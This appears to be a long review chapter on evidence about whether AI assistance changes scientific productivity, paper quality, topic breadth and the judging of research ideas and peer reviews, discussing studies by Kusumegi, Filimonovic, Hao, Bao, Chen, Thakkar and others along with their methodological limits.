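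*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which people set and revised the goals while agents ran X-ray studies of structures built from nanoparticles. The researchers kept every message between people and agents and among agents, and used these records to trace where each decision came from. About half of all decisions used input from another participant, and 59% to 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant. It may therefore be impossible to credit a discovery in such work to a single participant.

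Such an audit could show whether a person had steered Anthropic's agents towards the enzyme. It would miss advice that people gave outside the recorded messages, such as a conversation that led someone to choose the database. It also could not show what the model had learned in training, so investigators would need Anthropic's training records as well as the transcripts to test the company's account fully.

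## Whether AI assistance raises scientific output and its quality

To find out whether AI changes science as a whole, researchers compare very large numbers of papers. Most authors don't say whether they used AI, so much of the evidence depends on guessing who did.

### Finding AI in two million preprints

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and other subjects), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). They left the main AI subfields out of their measure of output because those subfields were growing quickly anyway.

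They took abstracts from before ChatGPT, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word occurred in the two versions. They then treated every later abstract as a mixture:

observed text = (1 − α) × human text + α × AI text

Here α is the share of sentences that AI wrote or changed. If a word occurs in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences, and 2% of the sentences in a collection of abstracts, then α for that collection is about 25%, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. A single word is weak evidence about a single abstract, so the method combines many words. Kusumegi and colleagues counted a paper as AI-assisted if its estimated α was above 10%.

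The researchers dated an author's adoption to their first flagged paper. They compared adopters' monthly output before and after adoption with the output of authors whose papers the method never flagged. They excluded the month of adoption because an author has to post a paper that month to count as an adopter.

After adoption, output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to the comparison authors. On arXiv, this was about 0.83 extra papers a year for authors who had averaged 2.38 in 2022. The smallest subgroup gain, 23.7%, was on arXiv among researchers at institutions in English-speaking countries whose names a program classed as Caucasian. The largest, 89.3%, was on bioRxiv among researchers at Asian institutions whose names it classed as Asian. This pattern fits the argument that AI most helps researchers who find writing in English hardest, although names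 are a crude guide to first language.

### More papers in the social sciences

A rise in preprints could consist of papers that no journal would accept. Filimonovic and colleagues instead counted peer-reviewed articles in economics, psychology and the other social sciences. In January 2026 they reported in ProMarket that AI users had published 15% more in 2023 and 36% more in 2024. In the October 2026 revision of their study, which adds another year of papers, the gains are larger.

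They looked for twelve words or word stems whose use had at least tripled between 2021 and 2025, and classed authors as AI-assisted if these words became more common in their titles and abstracts after 2022. They matched 53,709 such authors with the same number of others who had similar publication records, career stages and fields before ChatGPT. They measured journal prestige with a citation-based score, fixed at its 2019 value so that changes in a journal's own score would not affect the result.

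| Change relative to matched authors | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | +19% | +42% | +72% |
| Average journal prestige | no clear change | +1% | +1% |
| Author's most prestigious journal that year | +2.2% | +4.0% | +5.0% |
| Author's least prestigious journal that year | −1.8% | −2.3% | −3.3% |
| Most prestigious, for the same number of articles | +1.4% | +2.5% | +2.8% |
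| Least prestigious, for the same number of articles | −1.0% | no clear change | no clear change |

The authors averaged 0.64 articles in 2022, so the 72% gain is roughly one extra article every two years. Other ways of identifying AI users gave estimated gains of 52% to 88% for 2025.

When authors publish more articles, the best and worst journals they appear in tend to move apart, even if AI has no effect on any paper. Similarly, if you roll two dice, the highest number averages about 4.5 and the lowest about 2.5, but with three dice the averages are about 5 and 2. Filimonovic and colleagues therefore also compared authors with the same number of articles. In that comparison, the improvement in the best journals was smaller but remained, and most of the decline in the worst journals disappeared.

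AI-assisted authors also had 17% more co-authors in 2025, but they wrote 36% more papers alone too, so AI doesn't seem to have raised output only by helping people co-author more papers.

### Prolific authors are easier to flag

Comparing authors with their own past controls for lasting differences between people, such as talent or ambition, but not for changes that happen at the same time as they adopt AI. A researcher who wins a large grant in 2023 may hire assistants, publish more and start using AI, and the estimated effect of AI would then include the whole increase in publications.

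A less obvious problem with identifying AI users from their papers is that people who publish more are more likely to be counted as users. Imagine 1,000 researchers with identical records before 2023. Afterwards, for reasons unrelated to AI, half of them publish two papers and half publish six. Each abstract has a 20% chance of setting off the detector, so an author with two papers has a 36% chance of counting as an AI user, and an author with six has a 74% chance. The supposed users will average about 4.7 papers and the others about 3.2. The users will seem 48% more productive, even though AI had no effect on anyone's output.

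Matching authors on their output before 2023 would not prevent this, because detection relies on later papers. The example exaggerates the problem if real detectors make fewer mistakes than it assumes or authors' output varies less, and nobody knows how much of the measured gain the problem explains. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent date of adoption may depend on how productive an author is. Their authors' version, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, states more directly that "we do not provide causal identification".

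Other errors make the gain look too small. Authors who edit AI text heavily, or use AI only for code, end up in the comparison group. So do people whose co-authors use AI and who may benefit indirectly. When Filimonovic and colleagues removed comparison authors who had worked with AI-assisted writers, the estimated gain grew, though this also changed the makeup of the comparison group.

Detection may become harder too, because the words that signal AI use keep changing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 common words in 2.5 million full papers and found 796 that became significantly more frequent after 2022, and 71 that rose and then fell. "Delve", once the best-known sign of ChatGPT, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025.

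A better study would identify AI users from a source other than their papers, such as account records or a survey completed before publication. Even then, researchers who choose to use AI would differ from those who don't. The rise in output is consistent across archives and methods, so AI has probably helped researchers write more papers, but reporting the percentages to decimal places greatly overstates their precision.

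### Two measures of quality

Kusumegi and colleagues warn of papers that are polished but scientifically weak, while Filimonovic and colleagues found that the average prestige of the journals where authors published held steady or rose slightly. The two groups seem to disagree about quality, but their measures differ so much that both could be right.

Kusumegi and colleagues began with the complexity of each abstract's language:

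complexity = 1.015 × words per sentence + 84.6 × syllables per word − 206.835

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about −34, while one with 30 words per sentence and 2.1 syllables per word scores about 1. The researchers used publication as a rough measure of quality, checking whether each preprint from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

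Papers with more complex language were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024. Promotional language showed a similar pattern.

The reversal supports the warning about polished prose, but it was found among AI-assisted papers, so it doesn't show that they are worse on average than other papers. It also doesn't show that complex AI prose makes a paper worse, since authors with a weak result may let AI rewrite more of the text, or reviewers may mark a paper down because it sounds like AI. Many preprints also had little time to reach a journal before June 2024, though the researchers allowed for the month each one appeared.

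Filimonovic and colleagues' prestige measure excludes manuscripts that journals rejected. Suppose an author used to submit four papers a year and publish two, but with AI submits eight and publishes three, in journals of the same standing. Output rises by half and average prestige stays the same, but the acceptance rate falls from 50% to 37.5%. The measure would show no loss of quality, while reviewers would have twice as many of the author's papers to read, including more weak ones.

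Neither measure shows whether a paper's conclusions are true. A prestigious journal can publish a mistake, and a sound replication may appear in an obscure one. Filimonovic and colleagues cite evidence that a journal's average impact correlates with experts' opinions of its articles, which makes prestige a reasonable guide to the quality of large groups of papers. It would be a poor guide if AI had helped weak papers pass review, because reviewers' decisions affect where papers are published.

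This evidence supports only the first half of Duede and colleagues' prediction that scientists will "do more, less well". Researchers who seem to use AI publish more, but nobody has yet measured how much they refined each paper.

### AI as a research method and the range of topics

The best-known evidence that AI narrows science mostly concerns a different kind of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI in the research, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75%.

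The papers date from 1980 to 2025, and most of the AI in them is machine learning that scientists used as a method. The most common techniques include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which are often used on images. A geologist who trained a network to classify rock samples would count as an AI user, but one who classified them by eye and had ChatGPT draft the paper probably would not, unless the title or abstract mentioned it. Large language models are among the most frequent methods in recent years. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in the papers since 2023, but they call that part of the analysis preliminary.

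Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Among junior scientists who went on to lead research, AI users did so 1.37 years earlier. Scientists who write many papers have more chances to write one that uses AI, so the first figure isn't simply the effect of giving a scientist an AI assistant. Those extra chances can't be the whole explanation, because the advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they couldn't fully establish cause and effect.

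To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a program that maps each paper's title and abstract to a point in a 768-dimensional space, placing papers on similar subjects close together. They sampled batches of AI papers and batches of other papers, then measured the width of the region each batch covered. The regions for AI papers were typically 4.63% narrower. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

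Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" of researchers who gather around a popular result without building on each other's work. They found that the amount of available data best explained where AI papers cluster. This fits Messeri and Crockett's worry that scientists will study whatever suits the tool.

But the 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a measure of how much science as a whole has narrowed. When fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, the rest can still cover all the topics that AI papers leave out. Science would narrow only if AI drew people away from those topics, or if AI papers became a much larger share of the total. Some of the clustering may also come from shared vocabulary, because two abstracts that mention neural networks may lie closer together than their subjects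 are.

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) used a simpler measure, the share of papers that fall within a field's five largest topics. In most fields, this share was 20 percentage points higher for AI-based papers than for others. Papers using other methods were no more concentrated in these topics than papers that reported no method, so the difference can't be explained simply by a general tendency of researchers to choose problems that suit their methods.

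### Wider reading and new combinations

Researchers using language models seem to read more widely. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues used 246 million records of visits to arXiv to compare visitors from Bing with visitors from Google, before and after the change. Bing's users opened books at a rate 26.3% higher than the comparison predicted. The papers they opened were about two months newer and had fewer citations.

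This is stronger evidence than a comparison of AI users with non-users, because people who already used Bing got the chatbot without having to seek it out. But many of the visits still came from ordinary searches, which dilutes the evidence, and people may have opened papers without reading them.

Authors' reference lists changed in the same direction. After their first AI-assisted paper, authors became 11.9% more likely to cite books, though SSRN showed no clear change. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had 2.34% less citation impact. The shift toward books and less-cited works is better evidence than the newer references that authors were finding work they would otherwise have missed. Evans reported in 2008 that online access had made citations both newer and narrower, so newer references alone would not show broader reading.

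AI papers also appear more likely than others to be unusually original. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) analysed more than a million papers and defined creative papers as both novel and influential. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity. If 10% of other papers reached that rank, about 15% to 20% of AI papers would.

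The kind of novelty depended on how scientists used AI. Papers that applied an existing model to a problem tended to combine existing knowledge in unusual ways. Papers that adapted a model to the problem were more likely to introduce new phrases, which Ding and colleagues treat as a sign of new concepts. They too studied AI mainly as a research method. One of their measures counts citations over ten years, so it can be complete only for papers published long before ChatGPT.

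The papers that Hao and colleagues found narrow could well be the same ones that Ding and colleagues found novel. The first geologists to use neural networks combined two fields that had rarely been combined. If 500 others soon did the same with the same public dataset, many of their papers would still look novel compared with the older literature, even though together they clustered around one problem. The novelty of individual papers therefore can't show that a field is exploring more widely.

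*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) followed 775,323 scientists and found that after 2022 they increasingly published across distant fields and entered fields new to them. Scientists whose writing showed stronger signs of AI did this more, but they had already ranged more widely before language models were common, so much of the difference reflects who chose to use AI. The gap widened after 2022, which is consistent with AI making it easier to enter an unfamiliar field. Even if individual scientists explore more, science as a whole may not, because thousands of them could be moving into the same fashionable area.

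### Has science narrowed since ChatGPT?

Bekkerman and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring how similar papers were in each year from 2015 to 2025. They drew random pairs of papers from the same discipline and compared how often each scientific term appeared in them. The distance between two papers is 0 if they use the same terms equally often and 1 if they share no terms.

In physics and mathematics the average distance hardly changed. In computer science it fell steadily from 2015, as more researchers worked on deep learning, and the decline slowed slightly after 2021. Researchers who looked only at data from 2022 onward could easily have attributed the whole decline to ChatGPT.

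Standard statements about licences, data and authors' contributions explain much of why papers in the health and life sciences became similar faster after 2022, a trend that had seemed to confirm the critics' fears. Journals had been making their formats more alike, which spread these statements across papers. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, most of the decline in variety disappeared.

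So the literature as a whole shows little sign of the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found among AI papers. But the measure could miss narrowing, because two random papers in a large discipline share so few terms that the average distance is always close to 1. If every laboratory studying one rare disease switched to the same hypothesis, the average for all of medicine would barely change. Researchers' choice of topics also takes years to show up in published papers, and most papers from 2023 began before their authors had used a language model.

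The results might be different if AI chose more of the topics. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had five agent systems running on five language models generate 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same area, and stayed much closer to the papers the agents started from than later human work did. They also matched the subjects of later human research less well, though this is the least damaging result, since an idea nobody pursued may still be good.

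Tang and Yang measured what agents propose, but the effect on science depends on which proposals people accept. A biologist who asks for 100 ideas and pursues the strangest might explore more widely than before. But if thousands of biologists pursue the first sensible suggestion, many will probably pursue nearly the same one. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) similarly argues that AI's effect on novelty depends on how people use it.

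### A randomised experiment with 31,020 preprints

Wang and colleagues assigned AI feedback at random to avoid the problem of self-selected users. Their experiment covered 31,020 preprints from the first half of 2024, in 150 fields. They emailed the authors feedback on 15,542 of them, then counted how many new versions of every preprint appeared within a month.

Papers in the feedback group averaged 0.044 revisions, and the others averaged 0.039. Wang and colleagues correctly describe this as a 12.55% increase, but the percentage makes the difference sound larger than it is. The feedback group had 0.005 more revisions per paper, or one extra revision for every 200 papers, which is about 78 across the whole group.

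The average includes authors who never opened the email, so the effect on those who read the comments was probably larger. The email also arrived one to five months after a paper first appeared, when many authors may have moved on to other work. Feedback that an author asks for while writing could have a much greater effect.

Revisions rose by 19.9% among papers whose authors all worked outside English-speaking countries, but did not detectably change among papers with an author in an English-speaking country. This supports the argument that AI feedback reaches people who get little criticism from colleagues, though the effect was small even for them.

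The comparison group received no email, so some authors in the feedback group may have revised simply because the email reminded them of their paper. Wang and colleagues considered sending an email without feedback, but thought recipients would dismiss it as spam. They point out that authors in the feedback group made somewhat more substantive changes, though this result was only suggestive, and later used AI slightly more in their own writing. The detector estimated that AI had produced 15.0% of the text in their later abstracts, compared with 14.2% in the other group. This difference shows that the email had some lasting influence, but not that the comments improved anyone's paper.

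The experiment did not measure scientific quality, and revising a paper can make it worse. To measure quality, experts would have to rate the final papers without knowing which authors had received feedback. The study would also need a stronger treatment, because even if each extra revision improved a paper by a full point on a ten-point scale, the average for the whole group would rise by only 0.005 points.

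### Hours that scientists say they save

The survey by Codreanu and colleagues, in which scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. The team recruited participants through online panels, which may attract people who use AI a lot, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

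Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them checking saves about five and a quarter hours overall.

The reported time savings are also hard to reconcile with the largest estimates of extra papers. Someone who saves seven hours in a 40-hour research week can do 47 hours' worth of work, a gain of 17.5%. Publishing 72% more papers with the same work per paper would require saving nearly 29 hours. The gap is smaller if research takes up only 15 hours of the week, because seven saved hours would then allow 47% more work. Otherwise, either papers now involve less work or the estimate of extra papers is too high. The two studies cover different people, so this comparison is only a rough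 check.

Even when AI does save time, it may not do so at the stage that limits a project. In the survey, 44% of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

### When programmers misjudged their own speed

People can also be wrong about whether AI saves them any time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that the evaluator METR ran in early 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use.

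The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

That result describes tools from early 2025, and AI has become far more capable since. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but explained in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) why it couldn't trust the results. It estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by about 18% for programmers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. Some programmers were unwilling to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit.

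Self-selection can undermine even a randomised experiment once people depend on the tool. Scientists who rely on AI for coding may be just as reluctant to join a trial that could take it away. METR's first trial is still a useful warning about surveys, because its programmers were experienced and confident but wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, though it can't show that scientists in 2026 make the same mistake.

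### More code and fewer finished products

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared programmers' activity with the software they finished. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

At those rates, a team that used to make 100 changes to its code for every ten releases would now make up to 280 changes for 13 releases. The extra changes might have made each release better, but if they had made the software much more useful, more people would probably download it. Programmers may also be starting more projects that they never finish, or spending the time they save on testing and coordination, which AI speeds up less.

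Counting papers avoids part of this problem because a published paper is a finished product, unlike a code change. But it doesn't measure whether other scientists use the result, which is the equivalent of downloads for software. Citations to papers from 2025 will take years to accumulate, which is partly why Filimonovic and colleagues chose journal prestige.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

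One study that claimed to measure discoveries directly seemed credible for only a few months. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted in November 2024, described a large American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. It also reported that the best scientists gained most, because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing.

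Prominent economists praised the paper and newspapers reported its results. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked arXiv to withdraw the paper and said the author was no longer at the university.

The paper had been persuasive partly because, unlike the other studies, it reported random assignment, real laboratories and a count of discoveries. Its results also appealed to both supporters of AI, who could cite the 44%, and defenders of expertise, who could cite the advantage of the best scientists. The paper no longer supports either claim, but its withdrawal isn't evidence that AI fails to help materials scientists, because an unreliable study can't show that an effect is absent.

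## How AI changes the judging of research ideas and papers

Acceptance rates and journal prestige depend on the decisions of editors and referees, which AI is now changing too. Reviewers have more papers to read, and polished writing is a weaker sign of quality than it used to be. AI judges, which score or rank ideas and papers, could take over some of the work, but only if they can distinguish good research from bad about as well as experts can.

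### Scientists rate AI's ideas

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses about the questions in their own papers. They started with 121,640 recent preprints, 68% of them in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in the social sciences and 3% in chemistry. They left out arXiv because many of its papers don't test hypotheses and because language models have often trained on it.

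For each preprint, a language model separated the background and the puzzle from the authors' hypothesis. In one example, the puzzle is why borrowers who are jointly responsible for a loan repay more reliably than similar people who borrow alone. The human hypothesis is that group members monitor and pressure one another. Twenty-six AI models proposed their own hypotheses from the background and puzzle alone. To stop the models from simply repeating the human answer, Bao and colleagues discarded any background or puzzle with a sentence too close in meaning to the human hypothesis.

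Each author received five AI-generated hypotheses about their own paper, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. They rated each from 1 to 9 on how novel it was, how feasible it would be to test, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they would be to adopt it. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part and 5,259 supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings in the analysis.

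Fewer than 5% of the invited experts gave ratings. They closely resembled the other invitees in career length, publications, citations, earlier use of AI and subfield, but they may have been more curious about AI, or more annoyed by it. The ratings show which AI ideas experts value and whether AI judges value the same ones. They can't show whether AI's ideas are better or worse than people's, because the experts didn't rate comparable ideas from colleagues.

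### Similar ideas and missing null hypotheses

Bao and colleagues used a program to measure how similar the hypotheses were in meaning. Those from the 19 models that answered without extended reasoning were more alike than those from any other group, so a biologist who asks several such chatbots for ideas may get much the same idea several times. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced ideas that differed more from one another and from those of the other groups. The study did not establish whether the reasoning models produced a wider range of ideas than people did.

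People rarely proposed null hypotheses, which state that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. A null hypothesis about the loans might be that joint responsibility makes no difference once lenders have chosen equally reliable borrowers. Every model proposed null hypotheses even less often than people did, including the reasoning models and the two that could search the web.

Bao and colleagues suggest that this comes from the models' training data. Scientists publish few null results, and their failed experiments and abandoned ideas mostly stay in notebooks. The models may also have avoided null hypotheses because they were following instructions, which asked for "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses, and null results are hard to publish. The experiment didn't ask for null hypotheses, and models might do better if a scientist requested them directly.

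### Why scientists prefer ideas like their own

Some people give high marks to everything, so Bao and colleagues compared each rating with the same scientist's average. An extra point for an idea's probability of being true was associated with 0.31 points more willingness to adopt it, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists seem to care more about whether an idea will work than whether it is new, especially in biology and medicine, where a failed experiment can be expensive.

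Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own hypothesis. If two ideas had the same quality ratings, one that was 0.2 closer to the scientist's own on the similarity scale scored about 0.26 points higher on willingness. Scientists also rated ideas closer to their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel.

The scientists had already tested their own hypotheses and knew the results, so an AI idea close to theirs may have looked probable because the evidence supported it, not because they were biased. But a correct explanation that contradicted theirs would have been at a disadvantage. Journal referees often review papers close to their own work, and they may also prefer ideas close to their own.

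Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt AI's ideas, although they rated their quality about the same as others did. Nearly all of this difference was in the social sciences, where scientists at the top of the citation ranking were about half a point less willing than those at the bottom, compared with roughly 0.1 points in the other fields. Social scientists also gave AI's ideas the lowest marks for quality. Bao and colleagues think this is because social scientists often disagree about how to interpret their subject, which leaves AI with no consensus to imitate.

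### How closely AI judges match experts

Three AI judges scored the same hypotheses as the scientists, using the same criteria. No judge's scores correlated with the scientists' ratings above 0.35, so each judge's scores accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in those ratings. The judges scored most ideas a little above the middle of the scale, and telling them to use the extremes hardly helped.

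Some of the disagreement must come from the experts, because one person's rating also reflects taste and mood. Bao and colleagues therefore ran an easier test, in which an AI judge had to pick which of two ideas the same scientist had rated higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

They also trained a model of their own to predict the scientists' preferences. It gives each idea a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

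P(scientist prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If idea A scores 1.2 and idea B scores 0.4, the model predicts a 69% chance that the scientist prefers A. If the scientist preferred B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Training can also require a wider gap between the scores when the scientist's two ratings were far apart. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge agreed with the scientist.

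| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research model, scoring each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| The same model, choosing between two ideas | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Best existing model of human preferences | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Model trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Model trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |

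The score in the first row is below 50% partly because the judge often gave both ideas the same score, which counted as wrong. It did much better when it had to choose one, but AI judges' choices could change when the researchers swapped the order of the ideas or reworded the question.

For comparison, Bao and colleagues looked at reviews of 26,731 conference submissions. When one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time. The models trained on biologists and social scientists did slightly better than that, which is good evidence that AI can learn experts' unwritten standards. But this took a lot of data. The model trained only on the few ratings from chemists scored just 48% on feasibility.

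The comparison with reviewers also favours the trained models. A second reviewer has to agree with a stranger about whole papers, while the model predicted one scientist's ratings and could see that scientist's own hypothesis. Since scientists rate ideas like their own as more probable and less novel, the model could do well partly by measuring how closely an idea resembled that hypothesis. It would then be good at predicting the scientist's ratings without being equally good at recognising valuable research.

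Nobody tested which of the hypotheses were true, so all these figures measure agreement with experts who may be wrong. Bao and colleagues point out that scientists keep revising what they consider novel or plausible, and a model trained on their current preferences won't make those revisions for them.

### Did AI make null findings rarer?

Bao and colleagues link their survey to a trend in published research, but that part of their argument is much weaker. They searched the abstracts of 38.9 million medical and social science papers published from 2010 to 2025 for claims of no effect, no difference or no relationship. On average, 74% of the medical abstracts and 77% of the social science abstracts contained no such claims.

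That share had been falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, then rose sharply. It rose more in medicine, where more papers involve AI. Bao and colleagues conclude that language models are suppressing null claims.

Other changes after 2022 could also explain the rise, such as a different mix of journals or more studies of kinds that seldom report null results. Comparing two fields can't rule these out. The measure of AI use counts papers that mention AI as a method or topic, so it misses a drug trial paper whose abstract was rewritten with ChatGPT. The program recognises null claims by their wording, so it could miss a null finding if AI editing changed "no significant difference" to "comparable outcomes". A more direct test would be to have language models edit thousands of abstracts that report null findings, then count how many still report them.

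Losing null results would distort the published evidence. If a drug has no effect, chance will make about half the studies of it look slightly positive and half slightly negative. In a simulation by Bao and colleagues, all of the positive studies are published but only 2% of the negative ones are. The average published effect is then about 0.77 times the typical error of a single study, and running more studies doesn't reduce it. The distortion almost vanishes for a drug whose real effect is three times that error. The simulation assumes the 98% loss, so it illustrates the harm but doesn't show that AI causes it.

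### An AI judge that favoured AI-assisted work

The survey asked about ideas that came entirely from AI, while *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) studied students who developed ideas with its help. Thirty-five student teams each wrote a one-page research proposal about language technology or machine learning and revised it a week later, which gave 70 proposals in all. Eighteen teams worked with AI, and members of the other 17 worked only with one another. The teams addressed preset research questions, including how to reduce false statements by language models and how to predict a paper's citations.

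Human reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The AI-assisted proposals averaged 0.04 points higher for overall quality (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.40). This difference was not significant, but AI assistance could still have raised or lowered the average by about a third of a point. They scored slightly higher for novelty and soundness and slightly lower for feasibility, clarity and breadth of application, but none of these differences was clear either.

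The comparison teams had human partners, so AI may still have helped the students about as much as a fellow student would.

At least in this study, another week's work on a proposal improved it more dependably than having an AI partner did. The second versions scored 0.18 points higher on average, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.30. Teams without AI gained 0.24 points and teams with AI gained 0.13, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

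Chen and colleagues then had four language models judge the same proposals. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human scores. It was off by 0.48 points on average, while individual reviewers were off by 0.57 from their own panel's average. But GPT-4.1 was worse at ranking the proposals. It picked the panel's top proposal for 55% of the questions, compared with 70% for individual reviewers.

A judge can get close to the right scores without ranking anything correctly. If the panel gives three proposals 3.2, 3.5 and 3.8, a judge that gives all of them 3.5 is off by only 0.2 points on average but doesn't identify the best one. The human figures also make the reviewers look somewhat better than they were, because each reviewer's own score counted towards the panel's average.

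GPT-4.1 also gave higher marks to the AI-assisted proposals, although the human reviewers saw almost no difference.

| Overall quality | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average from human reviewers | 3.45 | 3.41 |
| Average from GPT-4.1 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Human average of 4 or more | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 score of 4 or more | 94% | 76% |

A funder that used GPT-4.1 to shortlist every proposal with a score of at least 4 would have kept 34 of the 36 AI-assisted proposals and 26 of the 34 others. GPT-4.1's scores differed most from people's on breadth of application, where GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher than the others and people scored them 0.16 points lower. AI may describe an idea's uses in general, confident terms that another language model scores highly and a specialist doubts, though the study didn't test this.

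The evidence for this preference is only suggestive. When Chen and colleagues compared proposals across all six ratings, the difference between GPT-4.1's preference and the reviewers' fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Their test also treated the two versions of each proposal as independent, although both came from the same team. Chen and colleagues reported the comparison only for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models.

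A more serious limitation is that teams with and without AI worked on the same question in only one of the 20 cases. If the AI-assisted teams happened to get questions with broader uses, GPT-4.1's judgements might reflect the questions rather than the AI assistance. Students' one-page plans may also be a poor guide to how AI affects experienced scientists, and nobody carried out the plans to see which ones worked.

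Even so, the result lends some support to the suspicion that AI judges were too generous to the 936 agents' studies on alphaXiv. Correcting for such a preference afterwards would be hard, because the best programs Chen and colleagues tried correctly identified whether a proposal came from a team with AI in only about two-thirds of cases. Always giving the same answer would have been right in 51%.

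### AI feedback for peer reviewers

AI can also help human reviewers without replacing their judgement. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference with 11,603 submissions. In October and November 2024, they randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews to receive comments from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

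About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system could reply with suggestions. It looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. For example, one reviewer asked only how a method performed on the language model Llama. The system pointed out that a table seemed to contain those results, and the reviewer asked instead about a newer version of Llama and a particular dataset.

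Only the reviewer and the conference chairs could see the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them. The system did not add criticisms of its own or change any scores. It cost about 50 cents per review, or roughly $11,000 for everyone selected.

Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Some reviews selected for feedback received no suggestions, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. Even with those included, at least 22% of the selected group made changes, so the feedback had an effect. Selected reviews grew by an average of 21 words after submission, compared with 7 for the others.

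Authors wrote 6% longer replies to the selected reviews, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% more in return. Thakkar and colleagues take this as a sign of greater engagement, which it may be, but the exchanges could also be longer because authors had more demands to answer.

Better evidence of improvement comes from two AI researchers who compared old and new versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version in 89 cases. However, Thakkar and colleagues chose the 100 reviews from those whose writers had followed more than 60% of the suggestions. Across the whole experiment, reviewers followed only about 18%, so the average improvement was much smaller.

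The feedback did not significantly change average scores or acceptance rates. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a gap that could be due to chance. This result is to be expected, since the system mainly asked reviewers to explain their comments. It seldom pointed out misunderstandings because its designers allowed this only when it could quote a passage that proved the reviewer wrong.

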